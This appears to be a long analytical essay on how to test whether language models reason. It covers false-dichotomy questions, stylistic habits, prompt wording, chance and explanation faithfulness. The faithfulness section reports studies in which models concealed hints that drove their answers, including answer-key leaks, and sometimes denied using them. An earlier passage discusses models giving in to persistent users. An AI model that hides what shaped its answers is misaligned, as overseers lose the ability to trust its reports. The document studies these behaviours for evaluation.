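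An either-or question assumes that exactly one of its options is right. For example, someone might ask whether a team's delays come from untrained staff or a bad system for assigning work. This is a false dichotomy if both caused the delays or neither did. Otherwise the dichotomy is genuine, and the best reply is the right option.

There is a good case for the test, because the words "people or process" don't reveal whether the choice is false. The model has to work that out from the facts. Suppose the manager's notes show that the same staff met every deadline with the same procedures until a price cut doubled the number of customers. To identify the extra customers as the cause, a model has to see that unchanged staff and procedures can't by themselves explain the missed deadlines. Every sentence in the notes is true and ordinary, so the model can't pass by spotting something odd, as it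 could with a "dolphin choir" in a paper about supply chains.

This argument applies only if the tester supplies the facts. If the manager asks the question without any notes, "clear priorities" is a guess, and nobody can tell whether it is a better answer than "process".

### A model that changes its mind

Whether AI can reason is often posed as an either-or question too. In *Can AI reason?*, the Substack writer aelarsson describes arguing about it with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini for several hours. ChatGPT at first resisted the comparison with people because they have lived experience to reason from. aelarsson replied that lived experience is, technically, a stored record of events from which people draw conclusions, and suggested asking instead whether humans reason in the same way as AI. ChatGPT eventually replaced "AI doesn't reason" with the view that AI reasons in some sense, but without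 what makes reasoning personally meaningful to humans. aelarsson then told it that its resistance, revision and concession were the evidence that it reasons.

The new position is more careful than a plain yes or no, and aelarsson is right that a model's first reply to such a question shows very little. But the user supplied the main steps, including the new account of lived experience and the reversed question, so a model that tends to give in to persistent users would have reached much the same position. ChatGPT did resist for several rounds, which a model that only flattered the user presumably wouldn't do, but post-training could also produce a habit of objecting politely before agreeing.

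To help separate these explanations, the user could start a new conversation and press the model just as hard towards the opposite conclusion, using deliberately bad arguments. If the model revised its categories just as readily, the first revision was a response to pressure. If it revised them only in response to the good arguments, aelarsson would have much better evidence.

### "Not X but Y"

Rejecting a choice in favour of something deeper also suits the way chatbots write. In *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious*, an article for The Atlantic, Oremus (2026) describes "It's not X, it's Y" as perhaps the best-known habit of AI prose. Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI text, estimates that "not just X but Y" sentences are three times as common in AI writing as in human writing. A product manager at OpenAI acknowledged to Oremus that ChatGPT uses such contrasts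 too often.

Estimates vary with what researchers count. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry study of web articles that put GPT-6 Astra at roughly 12 times the human rate, but the study used a broader category that included "rather than" and "does not". *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history* (Dolan, 2026) reports early signs that models overuse the figure in some genres and underuse it in others.

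People write this way too. In *Your shareholder letter sounds like ChatGPT wrote it* (2026), Liebergall reports that the magazine Barron's found the phrasing in 49 documents from large American companies in 2023 and 208 in 2025. One of the companies, Schwab, said a human had written its example.

Correcting a mistaken view is normal, so a high rate doesn't show that the contrasts are pointless. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) therefore examined whether the context called for the contrasts. They collected 5,285 answers from five commercial models to Chinese prompts and looked for the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y". It appeared 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely in the answers as in a sample of human writing. The team then sorted 307 of the models' uses by whether anything in the context made X worth rejecting and whether rejecting it told the reader anything new.

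One of their examples is the sentence "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" (the speed of reading and writing files). The contrast is useful if the user has just upgraded the processor without success, but unnecessary if nobody has blamed the processor or the answer has already ruled it out.

By this standard, 52.8% of the models' contrasts were correct but unneeded, compared with 33.3% of the human ones. In a commentary on the footballer Lionel Messi's World Cup title, for instance, a model wrote that the title was not about his finally winning and called it a redemption that had taken him over twenty years, though nobody had said it was only about winning. Only four of the 307 uses were wrong. The comparison with people is rough, because there were just 33 usable human contrasts and they came from responses to different prompts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 assigned the labels, and the team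 then audited them.

An either-or question makes this habit hard to detect. When a model rejects a view unprompted, a reader can ask who held it. In the test, the tester has already named two options, so even a contrast the model produced out of habit looks like a response to the question. However, none of these counts measures how often models reject either-or questions. A model might use "not X but Y" constantly in essays and still choose an option when a user offers two. Style is therefore a plausible explanation for a reframing, but only an experiment with control items could show how many reframings it accounts for.

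Post-training may have encouraged the habit. The computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty told Oremus that human reviewers plausibly gave such sentences high marks, and Oremus suggests that the sentences give an impression of nuance. Peng and colleagues found some support for this in two public collections of rated answers, where the preferred answers were 14.7% and 26.5% more likely to contain the construction than the rejected ones. This evidence is only correlational. Post-training also doesn't always produce the habit, since 10 of the 12 small open models they examined used the construction much less than people did.

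Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that the problem comes from rating one pair of responses at a time. A rater may credit a response for saying what it rejects, without seeing how tiresome this becomes when repeated throughout a long text. A tester who reads only one reply likewise cannot see a habit that shows up only over many replies.

### What developers tell their models

A model may also decline a simple choice because its developer has told it that it can. Chatbots receive a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) allows Claude to decline to give a yes-or-no or one-word answer about complex or contested issues and people, and instead give a nuanced answer and explain why a short one would be inappropriate.

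Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, traces this permission to April 2026. He describes it as a guard against users who force a model to answer yes or no to a controversial question and then share a screenshot. A nuanced reply to such a question may therefore partly reflect a company's wish to avoid embarrassment.

The permission appears among instructions about even-handedness on moral and political questions, so it doesn't obviously cover a support team's deadlines. In the same prompt, Anthropic also tells Claude to keep caveats brief and spend most of the response on the main answer, which should discourage evasive replies.

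OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour and as a target that the company trains towards and evaluates against. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update of 18 August clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. A false dichotomy contains such a premise, that one of the two options must be right.

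But OpenAI doesn't want nuance in every answer. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* reports that in an earlier version of the rulebook, the example of a good answer to "Do Black lives matter?" was an unequivocal yes.

These rules make a model more likely to reject an either-or choice, but it still has to identify which choices to reject, so a reply that follows a rule can involve reasoning. The rules do make a single reply weaker evidence of reasoning, since a model that applied them too broadly would reject genuine choices as well.

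A tester can check part of this by asking the questions both in Anthropic's consumer apps and outside them, then comparing the rates of rejection. The prompts that Anthropic publishes are for those apps, as Willison notes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), and developers can reach the same models without them. A difference would suggest that the apps' instructions matter. If there were none, the behaviour could still come from training.

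### The safety of "it depends"

A model that says the answer depends on several factors can hardly be wrong, unlike one that picks "process". The same is true of a model that offers a vague third view. If the chatbot tells the manager that the real issue is how the organisation handles change, almost any later discovery about the team will seem to fit.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) shows how often models take a middle position when offered one. The researchers asked 24 models to compare pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy. In one version the models had to choose. In the other they could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", and they did so in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons. When the researchers gave the models concrete dilemmas with the extra options, Llama models mostly still made a choice, but some small Mistral models almost never did.

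A model could pass every false-dichotomy test by always answering "depends", but some of these neutral replies seem to have been informative. Mahajan and colleagues ranked the values by each model's stated preferences and again by its choices in the dilemmas, where it had to pick one of two actions. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when it had to choose between values in stating its preferences, and about 0.7 when it could answer neutrally. It had apparently used the neutral options when its preference between two values was weak, as a thoughtful respondent would.

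The experiment concerned values, and "it depends" is a reasonable answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy. Models may be more decisive about a question of fact. The experiment also offered neutral options, whereas in the usual informal test the model has to volunteer a third view. Adding "or is it neither?" to the question changes the test and should make models reject the either-or choice more often.

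### Matched dichotomies

To find out whether a model rejects choices because they are false, a tester needs genuine dichotomies as control items. The two versions of a question should differ in a single fact, as in this pair about a bakery:

- **Shared text:** Our loaves have come out flat since Monday, when a new baker started, we switched to a new recipe and we installed a new oven. On Wednesday our old baker came back and made one batch with each recipe.
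- **False version:** Both batches were flat. Is the problem the new baker or the new recipe?
- **Genuine version:** Only the batch made with the new recipe was flat. Is the problem the new baker or the new recipe?

In the false version, the old baker got flat loaves even with the old recipe, so neither option explains the failure and the new oven is the most likely cause. In the genuine version, the old recipe worked in the new oven, so the answer is the recipe. Both versions mention the oven, so a model can't pass just by picking out the extra detail.

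Suppose a tester writes 40 such pairs and gives them to two models, with a fresh conversation for each question.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| False choices rejected (of 40) | 36 | 28 |
| Genuine choices rejected (of 40) | 30 | 4 |
| Hit rate | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| False alarm rate | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Selectivity | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Model X rejects three quarters of the genuine choices, so whether a choice is false makes little difference to what it does. It appears to reason more deeply than model Y only when the false choices are considered alone. With 40 questions of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for model X's selectivity is about −0.01 to 0.31, which includes zero, while model Y's is about 0.43 to 0.77. Model Y also has a d-prime of 1.8, compared with 0.6 for model X, so its lead isn't just a result of its threshold for objecting. If a quarter of a manager's either-or questions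 are false dichotomies, only 29% of model X's rejections will be justified, compared with 70% of model Y's.

The set needs variety to prevent other shortcuts. In some of the false versions, both options should be right. Otherwise, a model could pass by always looking for a third cause. In the genuine versions, the first option should be right half the time. People who know the subject should answer every question before any model does, because a category such as "process" is so broad that a determined reader can fit almost anything into it.

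### Scoring the new frame

Counting rejections is still too generous, because a model can reject a false choice and put something equally false in its place. For the bakery, "It's neither the baker nor the recipe, it's your flour supplier" rejects the right things, but the notes don't mention a change of supplier. A scoring rule fixed in advance could ask three questions about each reply:

1. Does it reject the choice? A reply that blames the recipe and adds that it may not suit the new oven has still chosen the recipe.
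2. Is the new frame correct? The facts must count against the original options as they stand and in favour of what replaces them. The tester should list the acceptable answers beforehand, and for the bakery could include anything else that the two batches shared, such as the yeast, provided that the reply presents it as a possibility.
3. Is the new frame useful? It should give the user something to do that neither option would have suggested, such as checking the oven's temperature.

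Counting only the rejections that offer a correct new frame may change the ranking, even without the control items. Suppose model X rejected 36 false choices and offered a correct new frame for 15 of them, while model Y rejected 28 and offered one for 24. X would have rejected more, but it would have handled 38% of the false choices correctly, compared with 60% for Y. Every rejection of a genuine choice is an error, however well the model argues for it.

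A language model is a risky judge of such replies if it is told only to pick the better one. Peng and colleagues had two models compare answers containing "not X, but Y" with edited copies that kept only Y. Where nothing in the context called for the contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still preferred the original, with an average score of 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is a tie. GPT-6.1-sol preferred it only slightly (0.52). Neither model's preference was detectably stronger where the context did call for the contrast. In another comparison, that changed only the order of X and Y, the judge called the sentence about Messi "slightly odd logically" but preferred it anyway because it read smoothly and passionately.

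The same edit can help a human judge, who can delete the words that reject the two options and read what remains before scoring the reply. For example, "The new oven is probably to blame, because even the old baker's usual loaves came out flat in it" still answers the bakery's question, but "The real issue is how your team handles change" doesn't answer it and would fit the genuine version of the question just as well.

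## Asking the model to explain an idea or its own answer

Some testers ask a model to explain an idea, such as photosynthesis, in its own words. Others ask how it arrived at an answer it has just given. The second request requires knowledge of what the model itself just did, rather than of a subject such as plants, though people often treat the two requests as one test.

*Reasoning AI*, a blog post addressed to people "in denial" about whether language models can reason, mixes the two in a checklist of five signs that someone understands an idea: they can explain it in several ways, don't contradict themselves, adapt to the audience, handle follow-up questions and apply the idea to new problems. The post includes the phrase "an AI like me", so a chatbot probably wrote at least part of it.

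Most of the checklist describes how a good teacher explains things, a style that post-training rewards and readers find persuasive. The post lists comparing photosynthesis to a solar panel for plants as a good sign and "a metabolic process involving chlorophyll" as a red flag, although the latter description is accurate. Applying an idea to new problems is a much better test. But the post's example of a passing answer is that medieval trade routes might have developed differently if Rome had fallen later, and no one could mark that answer wrong.

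### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can use the concepts they define. They argue that a short exam works for people, even though it contains only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. For example, someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write haikus with the same fault, so asking for the definition reveals the mistake.

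Formally, an interpretation f of a concept labels every relevant text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. Let H be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A small set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every f in H,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

So any person who answers every question in the keystone set S correctly understands the concept. This guarantee covers only the interpretations in H. A model that misunderstands the concept in a way no person does could answer every question in S correctly and still get other questions about the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages. In their main example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

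The experiment covered 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. Each model then had to apply the concepts it had defined correctly. It judged whether examples fitted a concept, wrote an example that met certain constraints, and edited a text so that it became or stopped being an example. In a separate check for incoherence, each model wrote examples and non-examples of every concept, then judged in a new query whether each one was an example.

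| | Errors in classifying | Errors in writing | Errors in editing | Disagreed with its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

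Random guessing would give 50% in the first and last columns. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the figures in those columns so that guessing would give 100%, but the table shows the figures before doubling.

Overall, the models got 28% of the classifications and 40% of the writing and editing tasks wrong, which is a lot for concepts they could define. But some of these errors may have had little to do with the concepts. An example of a literary technique also had to meet three randomly chosen requirements, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". The labels could also be debatable. Claude made no errors when writing or editing examples of psychological biases, but it disagreed with the psychologists in 31% of judgements about whether a Reddit post showed a particular bias.

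The last column measures consistency, while the other three measure errors. Claude made the fewest errors in writing and editing but rejected nearly a third of its own examples. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, almost always agreed with itself, yet more than half of its edits were wrong, so a model can evidently misuse a concept consistently.

### Can people apply the rules they are given?

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't use, and that Mancoridis and colleagues gave none of the tasks to people. Both criticisms are fair. The post also claims that they inflated their results by doubling the error rates, and halves all the rates to correct for this. But they hadn't doubled the rates for writing and editing, so the 40% figures don't need halving.

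*Classification and Concept Consistency* describes a similar test on 187 first-year mathematics students at a highly ranked British university. The students classified ten number sequences as increasing, decreasing, both or neither. The researchers then read out the formal definitions and left them on the screen while the students classified the same sequences again. By these definitions, a sequence is increasing as long as no term is smaller than the one before, so 3, 3, 3, 3… is both increasing and decreasing.

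The average score rose only from 6.65 to 7.82 out of ten. When the researchers analysed the answers of 136 students more closely, they found that only 29% had followed the definitions throughout, while 57% gave answers that fitted neither the definitions nor any other single rule the researchers could identify. The 57% overstates the students' confusion, since it includes 22 whose only mistake was the sequence of threes.

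Everyday meanings of "increasing" may have misled these students, but unfamiliar terms also cause trouble. Asghari's *Surprises from mathematics education research* reviews an experiment in which Edwards and Ward gave eight students written definitions from abstract algebra. Ward had bet that his students would cope better with words that had so few everyday associations, but he lost the bet. When the students met a new operation called coset multiplication, they turned to more familiar operations that didn't help.

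A definition is therefore a weaker test for people than Mancoridis and colleagues assume. The mathematics students also produced 28 different patterns of answers to six of the sequences, which is evidence against the idea that human misunderstandings are few and orderly. But these results don't show that people fail as often as models. The students got 22% of the second round wrong and the models 28%, but the students had four options instead of two, and the researchers had deliberately included awkward sequences. The students had also only just seen the definitions and never had to state them.

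### Newer models

The closest thing to a retest is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), which checked whether ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with their own work. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 for examples they had written to fit a concept and 0.67 for examples written not to fit, so they disagreed with about 5.5% of the first kind and 16.5% of the second. The overall rate of disagreement in the 2025 experiment was 11%.

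The two experiments used different concepts and prompts, so it would be rash to conclude that nothing has changed. Both tested GPT-4o. Its answers conflicted with a third of its own examples in 2025 but were almost perfectly consistent on several of the 2026 tests, so the result must depend heavily on how researchers ask.

Self-consistency is also a doubtful sign of understanding. In the 2026 experiment, the more self-consistent models tended to reproduce more medical errors from a physician-validated list, even after controlling for their scores on medical exam questions. Mancoridis and Hitzig also acknowledge that they haven't fully separated consistency from a general tendency to say yes.

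Other recent experiments have found large gaps between stating an idea and using it, mostly in smaller or older models. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a Llama model recognised characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required applying that knowledge. The gap varied widely between models and tasks, and interventions closed part of it.

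A model can also carry out a strategy that it fails to describe. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) had models describe and carry out strategies in a simulated market. In one condition, GPT-5-mini described the right strategy in 25.9% of cases and carried it out in the same share, so the paper describes the gap between the two as closed. But in 14.8% of cases it described the right strategy without carrying it out. If there were 27 cases, as the percentages suggest, it described the strategy in seven, carried it out in seven, and did both in only three. A tester who relied on its descriptions would have underestimated it in the other four cases where it carried the strategy out.

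### Asking how a model reached its answer

When a model answers first and explains afterwards, the explanation can't have produced the answer. The model generates the explanation from the conversation so far, including the answer, and may just give reasons that usually accompany such an answer. Steps written before the answer can influence it, because they become part of the model's input. But much of the calculation behind each token never appears as text, so the steps may leave out whatever determined the answer. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer.

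In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's written reasoning often doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. They biased prompts, for example by arranging the answers to worked examples in a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted accordingly, but their written steps did not mention the pattern. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts that the models could still reach the right answer, so the answer did not always depend on the written steps.

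Chen and colleagues extended this work to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so a long explanation may still omit something that influenced the answer.

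Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same six types of hint on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download:

1. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint.
2. It answered them again with each hint, which always pointed to the same wrong option for a given question.
3. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option.
4. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

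On average, the models disclosed influential hints 69.7% of the time, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young scored the same reasoning with a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to three other models. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer.

| Hint | Influenced answers | Disclosed, according to Claude | Disclosed, second method |
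|---|---|---|---|
| "You" chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key appears in the question's data | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion is among the least disclosed hints when Claude judges disclosure and the most disclosed when the phrase search does. This is probably because the search counts any mention of the professor's view, while Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on it. Disclosure rates from different experiments are therefore hard to compare. Young's 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 is almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. He attributes the difference partly to his more explicit hints and broader definition of acknowledgement.

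Chance may also have lowered some of the rates. Young ran each question without a hint only once, so some models may have switched to the hinted option at random. In those cases, reasoning that didn't mention the hint would be accurate. This matters most for the supposed earlier answer, which influenced only 650 of 5,976 runs. Repeating the questions without a hint would show how many switches to expect by chance.

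An explanation can leave out an influence and still be true. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint planted in the question. Similarly, someone who recommends a restaurant for its food may be telling the truth even if an advertisement reminded them of the restaurant. The reasoning models cited in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) are harder to defend, because they denied seeing hints in a question while using them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary benchmark questions without planted hints, though less often in reasoning models.

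A user who reads only the final answer learns even less. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Self-reports by models and people

*The Quine Test* (2026) examined whether models know their own habits better than an outsider does. It compared models' descriptions of themselves with descriptions that other models wrote from the same information. In a replication with GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both kinds of description had the same average fidelity, 0.798. The models' self-descriptions apparently drew only on information that an observer could also have used.

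Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reached a similar conclusion about people. They reviewed evidence that people can be unaware of something that influenced their response, or aware of it but not of its influence. They proposed that people explain their own behaviour by judging which causes are plausible, rather than by observing what happened in their minds. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, quotes them as concluding that the evidence fits "the most pessimistic view" of how accurately people can report their mental processes.

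Critics replied that some of the supporting studies used unsuitable statistics, and that researchers should ask when people can report accurately. But even if people only sometimes misreport their reasons, a model's unfaithful explanation doesn't prove that it doesn't reason, since people who reason give such explanations too. A sensible explanation also doesn't prove that the model reasoned that way.

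### Checking an explanation

A tester can check a model's explanation of its answer by changing the cause it names. If a model says it preferred a job applicant because of her experience, the tester can remove the experience from her CV, leave everything else unchanged and ask again in a new conversation. If the model prefers her just as often over repeated runs, the explanation was probably wrong. As a control, the tester can remove a detail that the model called irrelevant.

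The rule a model states can also reveal a shortcut that a right answer would hide. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examined the rules that models gave for abstract grid puzzles. On the text versions, about 30% of the rules that worked were not the ones the puzzles were meant to test. In puzzles about which object lies on top of another, the models often relied on shallower features, such as how densely the cells were filled.

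When a problem has checkable steps, a reader can judge an explanation without knowing where it came from. When Claude 3 Opus solved London's horse race problem, readers could see that its working was faulty. A correct derivation would have proved the finishing order even if the model had copied it from London's blog.

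## Wording, chance and prior exposure to the question

A small change in wording, chance variation between runs, or the model's earlier exposure to the question can turn a pass on an informal test into a fail, or the reverse. Someone who asks the question only once, with one wording, cannot detect these effects.

### Layout and wording

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answers caused by wording, format or context that should not matter. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much layout alone could change a score. They gave models 53 tasks and changed only details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label like "Passage". In the worst case, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on a task differed by 76 percentage points between two equivalent layouts. The median gap between the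 best and worst of ten layouts was much smaller, at 7.5 points. Even so, layout could change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one layout, it trailed by at least two with another about 14% of the time.

Part of the effect of wording in older experiments came from the scoring. Some automatic methods look for the answer in a fixed format, or compare the probabilities of the listed options and ignore the model's written answer, so they can mark a right answer wrong because of its form. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions. On one set of science questions, Google's Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged whether each answer meant the same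 as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. They are probably right about a benchmark's average score, since gains on some questions offset losses on others. But when they had people mark the answers to 300 questions, only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 versions of the instructions. For the other 27%, the wording changed whether the model was right, so someone who tests a model with a single question could get a different result by rewording the instructions.

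Rewording the problem itself can have larger effects. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, rewrote benchmark problems about 20 times each, for example by making them more polite or addressing them to an artist, and had a language model check that the answer stayed the same. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of 500 school maths problems in their original wording. It solved every version, including the original, for 38.2% of the problems, and at least one version for 99.2%. The low figure is less bad than it sounds, because a model with a 95.5% chance of solving each of 21 versions would solve all 21 only 38% of the time.

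The eight models in that experiment were fairly small. Leading reasoning models can be much steadier, as Ku (2026) found in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, using 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). GPT-5 got 98.8% right when Ku simply asked for the answer, 98.6% when the prompt told it to work methodically as an expert instructor, and 98.6% when it could reply only with a letter. Claude Opus 4's scores varied just as little. But the prompt can still determine whether a model answers a catch question correctly, because the model has to bring up the deciding fact itself, whereas an LSAT question states everything the test-taker needs.

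The form of the question can matter too. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) asked models which word in a sentence should carry the stress. Larger models generally did better when they chose between two sentences than when they answered yes or no about one sentence at a time.

### From never to always

In February 2026 the independent researcher Heejin Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times with each of six preambles. One preamble contained a template called STAR, which tells the model to set out the situation, task, action and result. Another gave details about the user, including that her Honda was parked in the driveway. The table shows the results from *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*.

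| Text before the question | Answered "drive" |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Role and user's details | 6 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and user's details | 19 of 20 |
| All of these and further background | 20 of 20 |

The template's second step, which states the task, seems to have produced the effect. In all 17 passes with the role and STAR alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it wrote about getting the person there. Jo almost missed the effect because the first scoring program searched for the words "walk" and "drive", treated any answer that discussed both as ambiguous, and reported 0% for every preamble.

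*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* describes how Jo tried the template on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March. With the short prompt, the model answered "drive" in all 20 runs, and in all 100 runs of a repeat. Jo also placed the template inside the 60-line prompt of InterviewMate, a tool that coaches people during job interviews. With that longer prompt, the model answered "drive" in none of 20 runs with one user's profile and in 6 of 20 with another's.

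Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which may push the model to state a conclusion before it has reasoned. In one reply, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the template, noticed that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. The explanation is plausible, but that reply came from a separate manual test and doesn't look typical. In the main runs with the long prompt, Jo searched the answers for any sign that the model had noticed the need to bring the car. None of the answers with the first profile showed one, and seven with the second did. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and keep most answers to 30 to 60 words. Jo never removed the instructions to see whether the model would go back to answering "drive", and tried only one long prompt, so the effects of length, role and order can't be separated.

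A reader could conclude from the first row of the table alone that Sonnet 4.5 cannot reason about the car, or from the last row alone that it can. The template contains no facts about cars, so the model must have been able to supply the missing one. When Jo followed up the model's wrong answers to the bare question by asking how the car would get washed if the user was walking, the model corrected itself 19 times out of 20, although that question is a strong hint. A sceptic can fairly reply that the template also helped by telling the model to identify the goal, which a careful person would have done unasked.

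The failures do establish that Sonnet 4.5, without such a prompt, doesn't use knowledge it has. The question "Can it reason?" can't be answered here until the tester specifies the instructions. Chat products add their own instructions, so two people who type the same sentence into different products may be running different tests.

Jo's experiments also had no control items, so the template might just have made the model more likely to answer "drive". Li and colleagues tried a similar instruction, and it hardly improved selectivity.

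### One try and ten tries

Even with an identical prompt, GPT-5 answered the car wash question correctly only seven times out of ten in Opper's run of 53 models. A model that is right 70% of the time will pass a single trial in most cases, but the probability that it passes ten in a row is

0.7¹⁰ = 0.028

or less than 3%. A tester who asks once will usually call this model a success, and one who demands ten passes will almost always call it a failure.

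Testers normally have the opposite problem, since they know the results and want the underlying success rate. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of rates that are reasonably compatible with the results. The formula is simple when all n tries succeed:

lowest plausible rate = n ÷ (n + 3.84)

If all n tries fail, the highest plausible success rate is 3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84), where 3.84 comes from choosing a 95% confidence level. Mixed results require a longer formula.

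| Right answers | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 21% to 100% |
| 0 of 1 | 0% to 79% |
| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 17 of 20 | 64% to 95% |
| 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% |
| 100 of 100 | 96% to 100% |

A model that fails four times out of five can still pass a single try, and one that succeeds almost four times out of five can still fail it. Twenty tries are enough to show a difference between Jo's bare prompt and the template, but not to rank the three best preambles. Jo attributes a gain of 10 percentage points to the user's details and another 5 to the further background. But if the preambles with 17 and 20 passes were equally good, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 23% of the time.

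These intervals assume each try is independent and apply only to the question the tester asked. A hundred passes on the car wash question don't show how often the model would pass the tyre shop question.

### Why there is always a screenshot

Thousands of people may try the same chatbot, and those who get an absurd answer are the likeliest to post it. If the model fails with probability q and N people try once each, the probability that at least one of them sees a failure is

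1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

| Model fails | 100 people | 1,000 people | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 time in 100 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 time in 20 | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If 10,000 people try a question, a screenshot of a failure is almost certain to appear, whether the model fails once in 20 tries or once in 1,000. Even a genuine screenshot therefore doesn't show which failure rate the model has. It would help to know how many people got a sensible answer, but nobody posts that count.

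Chance can also produce striking successes. Ku's title refers to a 77-question LSAT on which Kimi K2 Thinking got every question right with one of the three prompts, and DeepSeek-R1 did so with the other two. The five strongest models averaged about 98% on the larger set of questions. At that rate, the probability of 77 right answers in a row is 0.98⁷⁷, or 21%. Five models with three prompts each made 15 attempts, so we would expect about three perfect scores, which is how many there were. The 98% average is impressive, but the perfect scores add almost no further evidence of the models' ability.

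### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that is based on viral failures and accounts for chance. The team, from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, collected social media posts about elementary mistakes, sorted the mistakes by the skill involved and wrote new questions for each skill. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising from them. Every question had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise and shocking for a leading model to get wrong.

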